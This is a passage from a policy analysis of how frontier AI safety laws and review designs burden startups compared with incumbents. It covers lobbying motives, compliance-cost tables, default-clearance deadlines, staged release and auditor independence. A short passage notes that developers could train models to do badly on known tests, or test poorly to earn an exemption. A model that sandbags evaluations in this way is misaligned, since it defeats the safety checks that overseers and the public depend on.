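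Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI laws fall hardest on "Little Tech", small companies that often have no lawyer or policy staff. They cite a study in which Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. They also suspect "protectionist impulses" behind some AI bills.

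The evidence on fixed costs deserves weight, but it doesn't show that these laws burden entrants at the frontier. New York's RAISE Act is one of the main examples, yet in its final form its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Andreessen Horowitz profits when startups do, so it would have reason to oppose even a rule that cost startups little.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) says the signatories asked policymakers for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions, partly on the ground that open models strengthen competition. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, so both gain when more companies can run or adapt AI models. This interest matches that of many entrants, but it may conflict with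 safety because nobody can recall published weights.

OpenAI also signed the letter, according to Lehane. Strict limits on open models would protect its paid products more directly than most safety rules would, so its signature is some evidence against the theory that AI companies support safety rules to keep out competitors. The evidence is limited because signing a letter takes little effort.

Slater also points out that changing a bill takes technical and legal expertise. In California, open-source developers organised and won an exemption from a law on checking users' ages, but smaller groups can't always do so. A company that doesn't exist yet can't lobby, so legislators hear much more from incumbents and investors than from the entrants a rule might keep out.

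### Telling the motives apart

Each likely motive predicts something different about which clauses a company will support and when.

| Explanation | What would point to it | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from entrants | Asking for duties on small developers, or for a licence | OpenAI's 2023 proposal; trade groups' objection to the revenue threshold; perhaps the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft |
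| Sincere concern | Backing duties that cost the supporter more than its rivals | OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois |
| A wish to override state laws | Support that depends on a clause blocking state rules | Such a clause in Anthropic's draft; but both companies backed state laws too |
| Fear of something stricter | Backing a mild bill while a stronger one advances | Anthropic's draft, which followed the FRONTIER Act |
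| Public image | Support soon after a scandal, or opposition in private | OpenAI's request after the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315 is the best example of a company backing a rule that adds more to its own obligations than to its main rival's, because Anthropic had already committed to regular outside reviews. The endorsement is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out entrants, because the bill's audit requirement covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. On that reading, incumbents' support for a rule shows that they expect to comply at little cost, but doesn't show that compliance would be expensive for entrants.

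The same endorsements count against the idea that the companies only want to override state laws. Transformer argues that each stronger state law makes safety campaigners less willing to accept a weak federal one. A company that only wanted a weak federal law would have opposed Illinois's audits. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic also urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Amodei wrote that any override should be "surgical". Anthropic's October draft fell short of that standard, and the company promised to rewrite the clause.

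Public image is the hardest motive to rule out. The blogger jeanne-s argues that OpenAI has claimed to favour regulation since its founding while consistently working to prevent binding rules. Political spending gives this argument some support. Kim (2026) reports in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a large sum to Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes separate state rules. But the donation was not the company's, and OpenAI's support for audits in 2026 is hard to reconcile with consistent opposition.

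### What share prices could add

Share prices could in principle be better evidence than public statements of who gains from a law, because investors risk money on their judgement. An event study estimates how much a share would have moved on the day of some news, given the movement of the whole market, and attributes any difference from its actual movement to the news. If a bill protected incumbents, their shares should rise more than expected when it advanced, and those of smaller rivals should fall.

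This test would work poorly for SB 53. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when Newsom signed it, and the developers that did are very large. If the law were worth $1 billion to a company with a market value of $3 trillion, its shares should rise by 0.03%, while ordinary company news easily moves them by 1% in a day. Detecting the law's effect with reasonable confidence would take about 3,600 similar events.

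Investors also tend to learn about laws gradually. In 1985, the economist John Binder tested the method on 20 major changes in American regulation and found that it often could not detect an effect, partly because investors had anticipated the news. The method would work better on a surprise that greatly affects one company, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market, if that company's shares were trading at the time.

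### How much weight lobbying deserves

A company's support for a bill should only slightly change an estimate of whether the bill gives incumbents an advantage, because all five motives can produce that support. Suppose direct estimates of a rule's cost, delay and discretion imply a 30% chance that it gives incumbents a substantial advantage. If incumbents support 60% of the rules that give them such an advantage and 40% of the rules that don't, their support raises the chance to 39%.

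A request for a particular clause can be much stronger evidence of who benefits from a rule. Suppose an incumbent would ask for new duties on small developers, while keeping its own unchanged, for 30% of the rules that protect it and 5% of the rules that don't. If a rule initially had a 30% chance of protecting the incumbent, such a request would raise that chance to 72%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a marked-up draft from a company's lobbyists is more useful than its press release.

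Reasonably firm direct estimates of a rule's effect on entrants should usually outweigh what companies' lobbying suggests. Under SB 53, the hypothetical entrant would face a small cost and no delay, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting the law. Lobbying deserves more weight when a rule gives officials discretion, because direct estimates are weakest there and a company that deals with officials every week may know how they would use a vague power. Even then, the best way to use a company's request is to recalculate the entrant's costs with and without the clause it wants.

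## Comparing whole designs and choosing features that leave room for entrants

Each design brings its own mix of fixed cost, delay and discretion, so a drafter can't choose them separately. The table combines the earlier estimates for two invented companies. The entrant has $200 million in revenue and $360 million in cash and releases one model a year, while the incumbent has $20 billion in revenue and releases five. Neither company gets a size exemption, so the differences come from the designs alone. As in California, the publishing designs require a safety framework, reports and incident procedures but no biological tests. The review designs require the tests as well. The 180-day wait and both refusal rates are assumptions.

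| | Publishing only | Publishing with an outside audit | 45-day review with default clearance | Open-ended approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant's compliance cost | $0.9 million (0.45% of revenue) | $1.4 million (0.7%) | $4.5 million (2.3%) | $4.5 million (2.3%) |
| Incumbent's compliance cost | $1.3 million (0.007%) | $1.8 million (0.009%) | $14.5 million (0.07%) | $14.5 million (0.07%) |
| Wait before release | None | None | 45 days | 180 days |
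| Entrant's cash used while waiting | None | None | $45 million (12.5%) | $180 million (50%) |
| Incumbent's lost sales | None | None | $247 million (1.2%) | $986 million (4.9%) |
| Chance of refusal | None | None | 5% | 20% |
| Expected loss from refusal for a startup worth $1 billion if approved | None | None | $50 million | $200 million |

Compliance and waiting would use about 0.3% of the entrant's cash under the publishing rule, 0.4% with an audit, 14% under the 45-day review and 51% under open-ended approval. The large jump is between the audit and the review. Measuring by cash overstates the burden, since the entrant would lose money during those weeks anyway, but the designs rank in the same order by lost sales.

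### Which assumptions matter most

The audit's $500,000 price is a guess, but its place in the ranking is unlikely to change, because an audit would have to cost nearly 100 times as much to burden the entrant as heavily as the 45-day review.

The cost of the review depends mostly on whether officials can start early and whether foreign rivals also have to wait. A 30-day overlap with the developer's own testing would cut the cash used from $45 million to $15 million.

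The estimate for open-ended approval is the weakest, because nobody knows how long officials would take or how often they would refuse. A well-staffed agency that answered in 14 days and refused 5% of models would cost the entrant less than the 45-day review, but investors couldn't count on that speed or refusal rate.

If biological tests cost ten times more, $36 million instead of $3.6 million, the order in the table stays the same because the publishing rules require no tests. The 45-day review would then use 23% of the entrant's cash, and open-ended approval would use 60%. Compliance alone would take 18% of the entrant's revenue, compared with 0.7% of the incumbent's.

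A publishing rule that also requires the tests can cost an entrant more than a review in which the government runs and pays for them. The publishing rule costs the entrant $4.5 million at the original test price and $37 million at ten times that price. A review that adds a 15-day wait costs about $16 million at either price. When tests are expensive, who pays for them can therefore matter more to an entrant than whether anyone has to approve the model.

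### Deadlines that end in clearance

American merger law has a well-tested form of default clearance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency asks for more information, the companies may complete the deal. The agencies can also end the wait early. In roughly 2% to 3% of cases, an agency issues a "second request", which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies hand over the requested documents. Those investigations often last about a year.

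Copying these rules for AI would make the average wait short but leave a small chance of a very long one. If 97% of models cleared in 30 days and 3% took a year, the average would be 40 days. Over six releases, the entrant would have a 17% chance of at least one year-long review, which would use up all its cash. A drafter can limit this risk by allowing only one extension of fixed length, requiring written reasons for it, and letting a developer strengthen its safeguards during the review without restarting the clock.

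Default clearance can also disappear over time. Most medium-risk medical devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k). Until 1990, a maker that had given the FDA 90 days' notice could start selling unless the agency objected. Since then, it has had to wait for the agency's clearance. The FDA aims to decide 95% of these applications within 90 days, but it doesn't count the time companies spend answering its questions, and the average time from application to decision has been around four or five months. If an AI model sells for 180 days, a wait that long would equal most of its time on the market.

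If a model is approved automatically when reviewers run out of time, a dangerous one can get through. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of deadlines, and a finished review would prevent 80% of epidemics that cost $1 trillion each. If one release in 1,000 would cause such an epidemic without review, the missed deadlines cost an average of $80 million per release. If the rate is one in 100,000, they cost $800,000. Hiring more reviewers reduces that loss without making developers wait longer. HSR filing fees rise with the size of the deal, from about $30,000 to more than $2 million, and a similar scale based on revenue could pay for AI reviewers without burdening entrants much.

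### Standards that a newcomer can read

Published pass criteria probably help entrants more than any other change to a review, since heart-device makers got decisions about 40% sooner after the FDA explained how it would judge them. The FRONTIER Act only partly provides such criteria for the Commerce Secretary's blocking orders. The U.S. House text requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that could remove the danger. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a cautious official has a reason not to.

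The safety drawback is that a developer that knows the test can game it by training a model to do badly on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting audit criteria for this reason. For biological misuse, officials can limit the problem by regularly replacing the secret questions.

A pre-approval rule could give companies that are catching up a shortcut like the 510(k) process for medical devices. A maker using that process has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which is much cheaper than proving safety from scratch. A frontier developer could similarly show that its model, after safeguards, gives no more biological help than a model that officials had already cleared. The rule would have to let an entrant use a rival's model as the reference, and officials would have to hold the comparison data,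 because the entrant can't demand its rival's test results.

However, if each model is compared with the previous one, small increases in the help it gives can add up. If each model could give 5% more help than its reference and still pass, ten generations could raise the level of help by 63%. Some all-metal artificial hips reached patients through 510(k) and later failed at high rates. A drafter can prevent this drift by requiring every developer to compare its model with the same fixed reference, and by allowing that reference to be replaced only through a full review.

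Accepting the system cards that companies already publish, as California does, saves the entrant a few hours at most. The main danger is that companies will publish documents with little substance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily. A short official template with a worked example would raise the minimum level of detail and help companies that have never written such a document.

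### Selling while officials decide

Making the government petition a court first, as Anthropic's draft federal bill would, helps an entrant with only one product, but it reduces safety by an amount that depends on what the judge must consider. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and that the judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Adding that requirement would not slow an entrant down.

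As a compromise, an official's order could take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already use 14 days as the normal limit for emergency orders issued without hearing the other side. The entrant, with nothing else on sale, would lose $22 million in cash over those 14 days, compared with $70 million under a 45-day order. The government would have to prepare its biological evidence quickly and show some of it to the judge in private, which is difficult but not unusual in national security cases.

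Staged release lets a company sell to some customers before it can sell to everyone. If vetted laboratories and businesses brought in 40% of normal sales during a 45-day review, an entrant with no other products would keep about $10 million of the $25 million in revenue it would otherwise lose. Officials would also see how people use the model. Staged release helps incumbents somewhat more than entrants, because incumbents already have long lists of customers that officials would trust. A public vetting process open to any customer would reduce this advantage.

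The safety risk is that a provisional release can become permanent before anyone has checked it. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Companies often finished the confirming trials late, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that such a trial be under way before approval. An AI rule could set a date on which limited release ends unless the developer has submitted its remaining test results. Staged release can't work for open weights, because a vetted user can copy them.

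### Relying on someone else's review

When a regulator accepts another authority's review, a company doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. This helps an entrant most if it falls in the gap between European and American rules. The EU AI Act already requires the invented entrant to evaluate its model, so an American state that accepted the European evaluation would add almost no cost. But recognition gives large incumbents an advantage over entrants that sell only at home, because the incumbents have several foreign reviews to submit and the entrants have none. A drafter could reduce that advantage by making domestic reviews as fast as recognised ones.

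Drug regulators rely on each other's work to different degrees. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Since 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has also relied on approvals by selected foreign agencies, including the FDA. It aims to decide these applications within 60 days in simple cases and 110 days in others.

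A company that can choose its reviewer will tend to choose a lenient one, so the most lenient recognised authority sets the standard. Accepting foreign test results reduces safety less than accepting foreign verdicts, because officials can still apply their own threshold to the results. For biological misuse, officials would need the unredacted evaluation, so the two governments would have to agree on how to share secrets.

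An entrant can also benefit from a licence that another company holds. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes possible licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Smith argues that licensing only the release would leave a model exposed to theft during training. If a cloud provider held the data-centre licence, an entrant renting its chips would share the cost of security. But three successive 45-day reviews would take 135 days, and the entrant would spend more than a third of its cash in that time. Smith warns that excessively complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies, and thinks speed may be a regulator's most important attribute.

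### Small developers with dangerous models

A size exemption saves an entrant less than $1 million under a publishing rule and about $50 million in cash under a review. Exemptions therefore help entrants most under the strictest designs, which lawmakers would adopt because they thought the danger was serious. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors defend its tiers on grounds of cost. According to a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, tying coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with federal red tape.

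Biological misuse weakens that defence more than most risks do, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Suppose ten companies sell models that could help equally with a pathogen. Nine run filters that stop 95% of attempts, and the tenth, which is exempt, runs none. An attacker can avoid the filters by finding the tenth company, even if it has only 1% of the market. Market share is a reasonable guide to how many ordinary users a defect will harm, but a poor guide to the harm one determined person can do.

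This gives supporters of capability-based duties a strong argument. A tested ability to help with a weapon is a more direct measure of the danger than revenue or computing power. A rule based on it would also cover a small laboratory with a specialised model, and the failure to cover such models was part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The rule would also spare a rich company pointless duties if its large model knows little biology.

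One reply is that nobody knows a model's capability before testing it. A rule that starts with testing makes every company pay for biological evaluations, $3.6 million on the earlier estimate, before it can learn whether it is exempt. Revenue and computing power are easier to predict, so investors can tell in advance which duties a company will have. If a low score exempts a company from further duties, the company also has a reason to test its model poorly.

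Lawmakers can also define capability relative to the leaders. Brundage and colleagues call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That suits a general audit regime, but biological danger doesn't fall when the leaders move ahead. A model two years behind might still help someone make a pathogen, yet it would be exempt, while a fast-improving entrant that had come within a year of the leaders would be covered.

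Testing in two steps answers most of the objection about cost. The government could run a secret set of questions on every model above a low computing threshold, and only models that scored above a published mark would need expert red-teaming and a laboratory trial. If the screening cost the developer $100,000 and one model in five scored above the mark, the expected cost would be about $580,000 per model. Because the government would run the screening, companies could not choose weak questions. It remains uncertain whether a model's written answers show how much it would help someone in practice, since the 2026 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from leading models. A wrong mark could burden harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

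Exemptions add little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable foreign model. They add the most risk when only a few companies have reached a capability and all of them guard it. This supports ending exemptions when a model passes the screening threshold, whatever its developer's revenue.

Open weights need separate treatment because developers lose control of them on release. In his article on openness and safety, Slater argues that open projects shouldn't be exempt but that their duties should follow what a developer knows and controls. By that test, it makes sense to require testing before the weights are published, while the developer still controls everything, but not to require monitoring of every later user. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by treating the release of weights as a change that can require a new report. For an entrant that relies on openness to attract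 users, a free screening test would take a few days, but a long review would remove much of the advantage of releasing quickly.

If officials can use a blocking power against companies of every size, they can stop some of the dangers that an exemption misses, provided they learn of them. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, which could expose a small developer that nobody audits. Rivals could misuse this channel, so officials would have to check reports before acting on them.

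### Lenient auditors and long queues

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Bullock criticised Anthropic's draft on this ground and expects the same problem under Illinois's audit law, because the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, no agency has explicit power to write detailed rules, and only an uncertain risk of lawsuits discourages auditors from being lenient.

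Evidence from other industries supports his worry. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from audits elsewhere, describes research finding that auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce more favourable audits. It cites the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well. It also describes an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, in which the company helped frame its auditors' questions. It concludes that a company should ideally neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly.

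Strict accreditation can leave too few certifiers, as it did for medical devices in the EU. The EU lets private organisations called notified bodies certify devices, and a regulation that began to apply in May 2021 made them all qualify again under stricter criteria. Only about 20 had done so by then, fewer than half as many as before. By October 2022 device makers had submitted about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates, and many waited 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 for devices that already had certificates. Makers of new devices got no extension, so the delays protected products already on sale.

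The AI market could be even tighter. Suppose 12 companies need an audit each year and two accredited firms can each do eight. If one firm loses its licence, four companies go without an audit, and the remaining firm will probably serve its oldest and largest clients first.

A queue for auditors harms an entrant more if the entrant must wait for the audit before releasing its model. Under Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act, audits follow a fixed schedule and a company can release models in the meantime, so a shortage of auditors leads to late reports and perhaps fines. If the law requires an accredited evaluator's report before each release, the same shortage delays the release for an unknown length of time. Drafters can therefore require strict accreditation for yearly audits, but should be much more careful about requiring it for tests that hold up a release.

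The FRONTIER Act deals with part of the problem. The largest developers it covers don't have to hire a licensed verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one that has capacity to accept work. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entering their market. But a developer that becomes one of the largest later has only 90 days to hire a verifier, even if none has room for more work. Suspending that deadline for any developer that proved verifiers had turned it down several times would reduce safety very little if officials tested its models in the meantime.

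Supporters think competition between licensed verifiers can improve quality. Fathom, a group that advocates this model, argues that verifiers can sharpen their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke a licence when their work fails. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because practices change. The bill relies heavily on the threat of revocation to keep verifiers careful, since it protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That protection should attract more verifiers, but it removes the restraint that Bullock thought Illinois would be left with.

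The threat also works only if officials can detect a bad audit. Bullock noted that an earlier draft of the bill didn't make clear what would happen if a developer's precautions were inadequate. The July text penalises a developer for failing to answer its verifier's recommendations, but doesn't expressly require the developer to carry them out.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to get more auditors without lowering the standard. Accreditation could have tiers and specialities, so that a small group of biologists could qualify to judge biological tests without being able to audit a whole company. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since Congress created it in 2002. The accreditation criteria have to be public. Bond-rating firms had no published criteria to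 meet until Congress required such criteria in 2006. About ten firms now qualify, but the three largest still issue more than 90% of ratings, which suggests that letting more firms qualify doesn't by itself produce strong competitors.

A public body could also appoint the auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a study of nine auditing regimes by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, reports that this arrangement reduces conflicts of interest but adds bureaucracy that may delay audits and limit supply. Whoever appoints the auditors, the companies could share the bill in proportion to revenue. If 12 audits cost $6 million in total and the companies had a combined revenue of $100 billion, the entrant would pay about $12,000 instead of $500,000. Combining public appointment with shared payment would remove both the fixed cost and the client's hold over its auditor, but the largest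 companies would have to pay for checks on their rivals.

Lenient auditors are a greater worry than long waits for an auditor when the audit judges whether a company's precautions are good enough, because a lenient judgement leaves the public unprotected while appearing to protect it. Waiting matters more when a company can't sell until the audit is finished. A good rule would therefore use a small number of strict, publicly assigned auditors for yearly reviews, and allow a wider pool of specialists, or the government's own testers, for any check that delays a release.

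### Warning signs in a draft rule

- Officials can stop the clock more than once, or nothing happens when they miss a deadline.
- The duty to comply starts before officials have published the pass mark.
- A developer that improves its safeguards during a review goes back to the start.
- Models already on sale are exempt, with no date on which the exemption ends.
- Every company pays the same fee, or must commission its own biological tests from nothing.
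- A company needs an accredited evaluator's report before release, but the law gives no relief when all the evaluators are busy.
- Officials may consider whether the market needs another model, or may hear a rival's objection in secret.
- A company can be exempt because it is small even after its model has tested as dangerous.
- The government can block a model at once, and the developer has to wait months to see a judge.
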